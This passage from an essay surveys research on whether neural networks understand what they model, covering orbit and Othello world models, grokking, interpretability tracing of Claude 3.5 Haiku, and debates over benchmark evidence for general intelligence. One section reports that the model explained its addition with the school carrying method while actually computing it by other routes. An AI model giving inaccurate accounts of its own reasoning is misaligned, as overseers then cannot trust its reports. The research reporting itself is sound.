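The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a network restricted to two positions is under strong pressure to compute something like force. A network given a hundred positions can instead work out the shape of the ellipse and continue along it.

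Liu and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They could read the force from the two-position network's activations with an *R*² of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.9. For the hundred-position network, the values were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. They describe the first network as Newtonian and the second as Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately over long stretches, so anyone who judged the two by their forecasts would have preferred the one that didn't rely on force.

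Liu and colleagues suspect that only a Newtonian network would work in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. An ellipse is a correct and compact description of an orbit, though it has fewer uses than Newton's equations, so the Keplerian network isn't disorganized like the skull copy. The Newtonian network got its advantage because Liu and colleagues limited it to two positions, already knowing that Newton's equations need only two.

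Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to testing a network by training it on a new task. Such training changes the network's weights, and they argue that this can destroy the structure the experimenter wants to detect. They prefer to freeze the network and look for a fixed linear formula that computes a physical quantity from its activations. Across their experiments on orbits and fluids, estimates from the frozen network could reach correlations above 0.90 with the true values, even in conditions outside the training data, while methods that retrained the network could lower the correlation to about 0.05. When they repeated the orbit experiment, they recovered gravity's inverse-square pattern from the frozen model. Retraining then made the model stop using speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass.

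Retraining can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of an exploding star, a network that had failed to learn the physics still predicted energy accurately after retraining, presumably because it learned how to during the retraining.

These two replies seem to conflict, since Liu and colleagues think the model lacks the map it needs to calculate gravity, while Internò and colleagues say they can read gravity from the model. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues measured the map in the codes that enter the network, before its layers have processed them. Either way, the original claim now looks too strong if it means that the model contains nothing Newtonian.

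It holds up better as a claim about which information a network uses. Vafa and colleagues chose retraining because that is how people adapt such models to new jobs, and information lost during retraining can't help with the new job. The theorem of Richens and colleagues likewise doesn't establish that an agent uses the information it contains to plan. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found a similar gap. They trained networks to report physical quantities as well as predict motion, and better reports didn't automatically bring better long-range forecasts. Their largest reported gains came when the network had to use physics to produce each step of its forecast. One network watched a swinging pendulum, then predicted the next 20 seconds by repeatedly applying a learned equation for the pendulum's energy. Its average error was 0.22 radians, compared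 with 0.88 for a network that predicted without such an equation.

### A network that learned the Othello board

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Emergent World Representations*, published in 2023 by Kenneth Li and colleagues. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its input contained only the names of squares, not the board or the rules.

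The researchers could read the contents of each square from the network's activations. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activations to represent a disc of the other colour and looked at its next move. Its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is mechanistic evidence, of a kind the orbit experiments lack, that the network's internal representation of the board helps determine its play.

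In 2024, a group of researchers examined how the network keeps its board up to date and found what they called a bag of heuristics. The network had many narrow rules for particular squares, whereas a person would apply one rule about trapped discs everywhere. As Kumar and colleagues report it, one rule is that if someone has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. Kumar and colleagues treat this bag of heuristics as an example of fracture. The network still seems to represent the board and use it, but to update it piecemeal.

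Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello, using a transformer whose top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. It was no better than an untrained transformer at treating two move sequences alike when they led to the same board (0.70 against 0.71), and it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It had the most trouble distinguishing boards that allow exactly the same next moves. In a related test, they trained a network to write out the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the board it wrote matched those on the real one. Networks trained to predict moves seem to represent only as much of the board as they need for that task.

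But another of their results is more favourable. They trained networks to answer natural questions about the board, such as which player has more discs. A transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an identical one trained from scratch. Learning to predict moves had helped with a different task, even though the network had scored poorly on the probe. The probe uses arbitrary labels, which may make it a harsher test than anything a user would ask for.

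### From memorising to a general method

Some networks memorise first and find a general method later. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 and called it *grokking*. The standard example is clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13, because 110 is one full turn and 13 more.

In a typical case, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer to do division on such a clock. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 51, because 2 × 51 is 102, which is one full turn and 5 more. They trained the model on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Within 1,000 steps it answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly, but for tens of thousands of steps it got almost none of the other half right. Its score on the other half then rose quickly and passed 99% at about step 79,000.

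Between step 1,000 and step 79,000, this network went from failing almost all of the unseen problems to solving almost all of them. Its score on the training problems was nearly perfect at both steps, so testing it only on those would not have revealed the change.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what a small transformer had learned when it grokked addition. It treats each number as an angle. To add 60 and 50, it in effect turns 60/97 of the way round a circle, then another 50/97, and reads off the final position. Completing a full turn corresponds to starting again from zero, so the same method works for every sum. The real network combines several circles that turn at different speeds. Nanda and colleagues also found that the circular structure had been forming gradually while the score on new sums stayed low, so the sudden improvement was misleading. Late in training, the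 network discarded its memorised answers.

This is a strong counterexample to the idea that gradient descent only ever produces patchwork, but grokking is sensitive to the training setup. Power and colleagues found that the number of training steps it takes rises exponentially as the dataset shrinks. It usually also needs weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, although other researchers have since produced grokking without it.

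Sheppard and colleagues tested whether their organizer helps by measuring how many steps networks took to grok division. With weight decay alone, the typical network took 98,000 steps. Adding the most effective version of the organizer reduced this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the typical network took 1,255,000 steps on its own and 11,000 with that organizer, although two of the eight networks trained with it failed to grok within four million steps. A different version of the organizer, also without weight decay, worked for only one network out of eight.

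The organizer contains no information about division and only pushes the network towards regular patterns, so the speed-up is good evidence that regularity inside a network helps it to handle new problems. It is less clear that the organizer has to learn what good order looks like. In one version, an organizer with fixed random weights also cut the time to 33,000 steps, perhaps just because squeezing the activations through two numbers discourages the network from treating every problem separately. In another version, the fixed organizer stopped seven of the eight networks from grokking in the time available.

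### Hints from larger models

Nobody can plot a language model's response to every input, so the evidence of fracture in large models is indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They conclude that it used different procedures for stationery and for birds. GPT-4 got both right, but they point out that it could have had either one general procedure or enough separate ones to cover every case anyone tried.

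Their more recent examples have the same form. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but failed when the list contained words. It could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but couldn't do the same for an ape's hand. With three attempts at each task, these results are only hints, and Kumar and colleagues claim only that large models may be fractured. Their hypothesis is also hard to refute from outputs alone, because they accept that a fractured model could answer everything correctly, as the skull copy does.

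Sheppard and colleagues find mixed evidence. They cite work in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after rewording that kept the meaning the same, and studies that found orderly geometric patterns in language models' activations for counting, colours and days of the week. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues for a more hopeful view, in which a transformer can track the independent parts of a data source separately instead of tracking every combination of their states. For three parts with ten possible states each, that takes 27 dimensions instead of 1,000.

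The answer may depend on the topic, which would reconcile these findings. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may form unified representations where they have plenty of training data and fractured ones where they have little, as we would expect from the grokking experiments. The same model could then have a general method for counting everyday objects but only a handful of unconnected tricks for a subject that few people have written about.

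## Studies of the internal workings of large language models

Researchers can sometimes work out how even a large language model arrives at a particular answer. Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* that we should look for intelligence in how a model reaches its answers. He was responding to Microsoft researchers who had given GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and concluded from its answers that it could reasonably be seen as an early form of general intelligence.

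Grzankowski objects that the wrong process can produce good answers. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s, tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2. He was reading unintended cues from his handler and the crowd, not multiplying. Like Pavlick, Grzankowski points out that we lack the background knowledge about language models that we have about people, so we have to find out what the models compute.

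### Reading, altering and tracing

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention copies information from earlier tokens, and a second component combines that information and adds facts stored in the weights.

Researchers describe this activity in terms of features, patterns of activation that stand for something, such as a particular bridge or the French language. A model represents far more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature over many units. To separate the features, researchers train a second network to rewrite the model's activations as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. They then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

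The simplest way to look for a piece of information is with a probe, a small program that learns to detect it in the activations. A linear probe computes

score = **w** · **x** + *b*,

where **x** is the list of activations, **w** is a list of numbers that the probe has learned, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means that the feature is present. If the probe works on inputs it wasn't trained on, the information is in the model.

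A probe may find information in a model that the model does not use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although the model only has to compute the next number. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a similar worry about climate simulations. A suitable program could find the jet stream in a simulation's numbers, but nobody would conclude that the simulation understands jet streams.

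Altering a feature gives stronger evidence of its role than observing when it is active. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but such a large change puts the model into a state it would never normally reach, so the result doesn't show what the feature usually does. Switching a feature off during an ordinary task is a better test of whether the model relies on it, although other parts of the model can compensate and hide the effect.

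Tracing is the most ambitious method because it follows a whole computation from the input to the answer. In the version developed by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, it works like this:

1. The researchers train a replacement model, in which labelled features do the work of the original's hard-to-read units.
2. They run one prompt and add correction terms, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
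3. They calculate how much each active feature adds to each later feature, which is its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. They discard the weak contributions and group similar features together, which leaves a diagram of the main steps.
5. They go back to the original model, alter the features in the diagram, and check that the output changes as the diagram predicts.

The last step is essential because the replacement could reach the same answer in a different way from the original. Without the correction terms, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Discarding the weak contributions typically makes the diagram ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that the model copied information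 from one word to another but not why.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and warn that even for those prompts, their diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Their examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but aren't a representative sample of the model's behaviour.

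### How a model adds 36 and 59

One of these traces shows Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adding 36 and 59 using several pathways in parallel.

One route to the sum of 36 and 59 is approximate. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A second route computes the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

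When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced the sum again in that conversation, they found the same parallel routes as before. The model had learned to explain addition differently from how it adds, presumably by imitating the explanations in its training text. So a judge who asks a machine to explain itself, as Turing imagined, may get a sensible explanation of a method the machine didn't use.

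Wrong answers might not expose the difference either. Suppose that the approximate route gave 89 instead of 92. The nearest number ending in 5 would then be 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 1. (The real model has some protection against this, since Beckmann and Queloz mention a further route that works on the last two digits.)

Part of this is memorisation, because the model has stored the sums of single digits, as most people have. But there are only 100 of these sums, and the model can reuse them to find the last digit in the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

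The model also reuses the addition table outside arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end, and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it had to predict the year. The journal first appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

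### A capital city in two steps

The same model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer could come from a memorised sentence similar to this one, or from two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" likely.

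Lindsey and colleagues tested this by weakening each group of features in turn. Weakening the Dallas features also weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Weakening the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged, and the model wrote something that wasn't a capital.

In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the model's features for Texas with features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only retrieved a stored sentence about Dallas. On a functionalist view, the Texas features have roughly the role of an intermediate thought, because the mention of Dallas causes them and they combine with the request for a capital to produce the answer.

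But the trace also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. The model used the two-step method and this shortcut together. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used several routes for almost every prompt they studied.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one token at a time, to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

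These features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted the comparison "like a", and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed such features in the rest, or the model doesn't always plan.

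Three groups have since looked for planning in models whose weights are public. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one, which they call backward planning.

Researchers first tested five Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights, on a simple case. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The largest model's features for "accountant" were active before it produced the article, and switching such features off made it worse at choosing "an". Strengthening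 them also helped the middle-sized models, which seemed to have an early form of the same mechanism.

Rhyming couplets were harder. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the second line. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound that ended the first line and chose a word to match. When Hanna and Ameisen changed that stored sound, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme any easier to end on. A few couplets did show planning over short phrases such as "in the night".

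Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They studied 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights and altered the activations at a single token at or near the end of the first line. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" after they steered it towards words that rhyme with "light". They also took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the models to fill the gap. The models produced the original rhyme more often than chance would explain, so the lines led towards it. They call this kind of planning universal.

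Jacopin (2026) reports the most sceptical result in *Planning or Improvisation?*, which describes an attempt to repeat the line-break experiment on four small models. Inserting a word's feature at the line break usually made the new line start with that word and did not change the rhyme. Jacopin then replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. In a separate test, the models responded most strongly to changes just before the rhyming word, but random features also had the most effect there, so the models may simply be more sensitive to any change at that point.

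Some of this disagreement is about where in the text to look for planning. Maar and colleagues got their consistent results at the last word of the first line, where the model needs to store the rhyme sound whether or not it plans ahead. Changing that sound is a bit like changing the first line, so a new rhyme at the end isn't strong evidence of a plan. Changes in the words before the rhyme are better evidence if they make the rhyme easier to reach, but Hanna and Ameisen mostly found that they didn't. Jacopin tested only small models and considers the result a limit on how far the original finding extends, not a refutation. Together, the studies suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a line around its last word and that smaller models mostly store a sound and choose each word as they go.

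### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue against the view that a language model is a practical version of Block's lookup-table machine, retrieving memorised text or continuing word sequences that were common in training. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts are connected, an idea they trace through much of the philosophy of knowledge. They then distinguish three grades of understanding by what the system connects.

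Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is the Golden Gate feature, which responds to the bridge in descriptions, in different languages and in pictures, and also affects what the model writes. Another model has a feature for eyes that responds to the word for "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to computer code that draws an eye.

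A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to form facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Experiments that alter activations suggest that the model usually recalls such a fact while it processes the name of the fact's subject. It does this mostly in the second component of its layers, whose weights link the feature for the bridge to the feature for the city. As evidence that a model can also keep track of facts that change, Beckmann and Queloz cite the Othello network, which updates its representation of the board after each move.

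Principled understanding connects many facts under one rule. The best example is a small network that learned clock addition (where 9 + 5 = 2) by rotating angles. Neel Nanda and colleagues switched off this general method to measure how well the network did by memorisation alone, then switched off everything else to measure the general method alone. This let them track each separately as the general method replaced memorisation during training.

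The induction head, a simpler mechanism, may be even harder to explain as looking up stored answers, although Beckmann and Queloz rank it below principled understanding. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan, and "Michael" later appears again. One part of the model has marked "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael", and a second part finds that mark and copies "Jordan" as the next word. This also works for sequences of random tokens, which the model can't have memorised.

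The argument succeeds in ruling out a pure lookup table. Shieber's calculation had already shown that a complete table wouldn't fit in any real machine, but it didn't identify what produces competent output instead. These studies identify some of the mechanisms and show that changing them changes the output. The evidence is weakest for the highest grade, because the clearest example is a tiny network that only did clock addition. Large models seem to combine related methods with cruder ones for ordinary addition, such as 36 + 59.

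Beckmann and Queloz also have reservations, because they see a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some general and some very shallow, with little central control. They compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and seldom consult one another. Good mechanisms can therefore be overridden by others. For example, researchers found a mechanism that correctly handles the logical form of a syllogism, whatever its subject. But models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument about fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how odd the statements are.

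People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people, unlike models, can override them and look for a few principles that explain many cases. They think this ability is much of why we trust someone who understands a subject, and that success across a wide range of tasks isn't enough to justify the same trust in a model.

### Many narrow heuristics

Beckmann and Queloz cite several critics who hold versions of a rival view, that the shallow mechanisms account for most of what models can do. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says models rely on combinations of heuristics, and François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning, says they reuse "program templates" learned in training.

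The view that a model is a collection of narrow skills explains well why models handle an ever wider range of inputs. Hanna and Ameisen found that the mechanism for choosing between "a" and "an" differed from the one for rhyming, and they suspect that models learn to plan one task at a time. A model learns to plan for a task if the task is common enough and planning improves its predictions enough. A larger model has room for more of these separate skills. From outside, a growing collection of narrow skills could look the same as a single ability becoming more general.

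Some of the best evidence against the bag-of-heuristics view is consistent with it. A model that adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a stored fact about last digits is arguably using a bag of heuristics. Tracing also favours tidy mechanisms, since a computation made of hundreds of small tricks would be hard to summarise in a diagram. Lindsey and colleagues didn't get a satisfying explanation for three quarters of their prompts, and nobody knows how many of those involve such computations.

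But a heuristic that works in sums, astronomical tables and journal references is no longer very narrow. In a 2025 study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated the widely used parts of a model from the rest. They looked at how much the model's average prediction error would rise if its weights changed slightly. The error rises a lot if many inputs depend on the changed weights, and hardly at all if only a few do. When the researchers removed the parts that hardly affected the error, the models became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text they were given.

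If most reasoning depended on tricks that each served only a few inputs, removing the parts of the model used for few inputs should have badly damaged its reasoning. The result suggests that models have a shared core for some kinds of reasoning, along with a large store of special cases. It doesn't show that the core consists of neat rules, because a rough heuristic used for thousands of inputs would also survive the removal.

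The two sides also disagree less about the mechanisms than about what to call them. Beckmann and Queloz accept that models have trouble working out an unfamiliar rule on the spot, an ability psychologists would call fluid intelligence. But they argue that a procedure learned in training can still be a form of understanding, just as a person who learned algebra at school understands it now. This seems right for clock addition, where one procedure covers every case, but less convincing for a procedure that works only for familiar wording.

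### What would make a structure intelligent?

Finding a mechanism doesn't settle whether it is intelligent. That requires a criterion, and these writers use or suggest at least four.

The most demanding criterion is resemblance to human processing. The model that added 36 and 59 fails it, because it described the method people learn at school but used a different one. A model that mixes rules with shortcuts might do better than one that uses only rules, because people mix them too. But the criterion would also exclude Block's Martians, and Grzankowski rejects it for similar reasons. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) recommends separating functional understanding, or what a system can reliably do, from human-like understanding. Resemblance then matters mainly for prediction. We can guess where another person will go wrong because we know how people go wrong, but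 we can't do this for a system that works differently.

A second criterion is whether the system uses a compact rule that covers a whole class of cases. Clock addition easily meets this criterion. A mixed model meets it on some topics but not others, so whether the model is intelligent depends on the topic. The criterion should also require that the rule determine the answer, which only an intervention can establish. A model that contains a correct mechanism for syllogisms but answers according to how plausible the premises sound isn't reasoning logically on that occasion.

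One could instead ask whether a system reuses the same representations for different tasks. This criterion gives the model credit for its table of last digits, which isn't much of a rule, and it also applies to language. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. Reuse is easier to test than compactness, because experimenters can change one part and see how many tasks it affects. By this criterion, a mixed model is intelligent to the extent that its tasks share parts, and Hanna and Ameisen's results on planning count against it.

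The fourth criterion treats understanding as compression and allows for degrees. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands something about its subject when it has an internal model that captures real patterns in that subject and reliably supports predictions. A pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data clearly better than chance. On this account, a system that only memorises has no understanding, while one that captures its subject's structure compactly and predicts well under many conditions has a high degree of it.

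Freeborn thinks most neural networks are somewhere in between. The "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" holds that their understanding is real but made up of pieces that each work locally and aren't united by a small set of principles. This explains how a system can solve a difficult problem and then fail at one that looks easier. Freeborn develops the account for networks in general and thinks researchers need to investigate separately whether language models understand language and whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

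Compression fits a mixture best because it comes in degrees, so we don't have to call the whole model either intelligent or a lookup table. But an overall degree can hide large differences between topics, or between answers on the same topic. A model may accept a valid argument about fruit partly because it sounds true, then reject an argument of the same form about institutions because it sounds false. Someone who tested the model only on arguments with sensible premises couldn't tell this shortcut from logical reasoning.

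## The record of AI systems across many tasks

The traces of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, explain some of its answers. Hardly any evidence of that kind exists for the systems that people were using at the end of 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues tabulated the evidence for the mental capacities that people attribute to language models, and behavioural evidence dominated for every capacity. Representational and mechanistic evidence was mostly absent for models that work as agents, taking many steps and using tools. A verdict on current systems therefore has to rely largely on what those systems have done.

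### The case for judging by performance

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI's performance is enough to show that it does. They use a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They don't claim to know exactly where the threshold lies, but humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

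They then set aside requirements that no individual person meets, such as being right about everything or mastering every subject. They compare the falsehoods that language models state with confidence to people's false memories. They also argue that a model can be intelligent even though it has no body and needs far more examples than a child does. Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent, and a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

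What remains is breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that they use to assess both:

1. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
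3. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and his co-authors judged in February 2026 that the leading models had met the Turing-test and expert tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier, because very few people would meet it.

They don't explain how the models do all this, and Bergen, one of the four, says "we do not understand why we were successful". But they think we can judge whether the models are intelligent without an explanation. In a passage quoted by Daily Nous, they argue that we infer other people's understanding from conversation and problem solving, and don't "peer inside their heads". They add that no single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates.

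They also complain about sceptics who always predict failure just beyond what models can currently do, and who move the prediction each time a model succeeds. I think this is the best part of their case, and it can be stated using Bayes's theorem. In the earlier invented example, the memoriser had a 30% chance of answering each new question correctly, so correct answers could count as evidence against memorisation. Someone who says that a model is "only matching patterns", without saying what pattern matching can't do, gives no probability to use in the theorem.

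The comparison with other people is weaker because, as Pavlick and Maudlin said, we already know a great deal about how people come to give good answers. Critics also object that language models lack world models. Chen and his co-authors avoid this objection by defining a world model so that having one requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances differed. Block's table would meet that definition, as it meets the one that Richens and colleagues use.

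Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, argued that the article shifts its definition of intelligence. It first defines intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then calls it biased to require tasks that involve moving a body. The article says an alien that communicates only by radio may be intelligent, but such an alien can't do everything the opening definition seems to require. Leaving motor tasks out of the definition could fix this, but the article would then have to explain which other human abilities a system may lack, and why.

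### What a test score stands for

The evidence in each tier is limited by its tests. In the Turing-test tier, Jones and Bergen found that results depend heavily on the persona a model is told to adopt. The expert tier relies on exams written for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that giving a machine a human test battery under standard conditions makes the result repeatable, but doesn't show that the test still measures the ability it measured in humans.

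A riddle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why a longer test may not help. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue if first examined later. Both descriptions fit all the evidence, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies this to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. A model that passes a law test may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when given the relevant text, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions imply the same performance on every test question, but different performance when a lawyer asks the model to find, compare and cite current cases. Adding a thousand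 more questions of the same type won't show which description is correct.

Reynolds mentions companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented material because the tools were built to retrieve real documents. An independent evaluation later found invented or unsupported material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a broader attack on the *Nature* article. They say that artificial general intelligence originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of this because developers train models on material resembling the tests. They also cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. People and models often agreed on the ratings. But when the evidence was thin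 or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input.

They conclude that similar behaviour gives no insight into the process behind it. Their own example suggests otherwise, since the difference in process showed up in behaviour once researchers looked at confidence as well as ratings. I think the example supports only the more modest claim that agreement on straightforward cases is weak evidence of a similar process, and that testers learn more from awkward cases.

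### Breadth without a common cause

Suppose that the tests are sound and a model really is competent at a great many things. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that this still wouldn't show that it is intelligent, because generality and intelligence are different properties. They define generality as average performance over tasks drawn from some environment. Someone who goes on to explain the performance by intelligence is making a further claim, which they call realism:

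performance on task *t* = *g*ₜ(*I*),

where *I* is an inner quality of the model and *g*ₜ describes how that quality shows itself on task *t*.

They illustrate the difference with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot at all three sports. The second decides that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails, because the sports make incompatible demands. Only the first engineer gets a good all-round robot, and does so without assuming a hidden quality.

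The third engineer fails because the story was written that way. If balance and timing were useful in all three sports, looking for a common factor might have been the best strategy. The example does show that breadth doesn't logically require a common cause, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular broad system has one.

Realism is also a weak claim unless *I* is small. Any model's performance depends on its weights, so the equation holds trivially if *I* is the entire list of weights. The interesting claim is that a few shared components account for most of the performance, which is close to the idea of compression.

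Dhar and her co-authors propose measuring generality by how success varies with difficulty. They use the formula

generality = 1 ÷ *S*,

where *S* is the spread of a system's successes along a scale of difficulty. A system that does everything up to a certain level and nothing above it has a small spread, whereas a system with scattered successes has a large one. But the formula has an odd consequence. A system that can do every task up to difficulty 1 scores about 3.5, while one that can do every task up to difficulty 4 scores about 0.4. The number describes how predictable a system's limits are, and it says nothing about how far those limits extend, so it needs a second number beside it.

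In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that any small set of numbers could measure intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a vast number of both, and nobody has a principled way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, just as plausible, would give a very different figure. Humans look general to us partly because we choose tasks that suit humans. We would look less general if the tasks included echolocation, which dolphins do well.

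They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect artificial intelligence to be "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks, poor performance at others, and occasional errors that hardly any person would make. This makes an isolated success or failure much less informative. A ridiculous mistake may reveal only a blind spot, as an optical illusion does in us, and a high IQ test score doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to come with such a score in people.

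Their view supports Chen and his co-authors against critics who collect absurd errors, but it also makes "human-level" hard to interpret. If any pattern of failure counts as strange intelligence, no failure is evidence against intelligence, and defenders of the idea are doing what the *Nature* article accuses sceptics of doing. The idea is more useful when it comes with a prediction about where a system will fail.

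### Paid projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, which is much closer to ordinary work than an exam is. It measures how often evaluators consider the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

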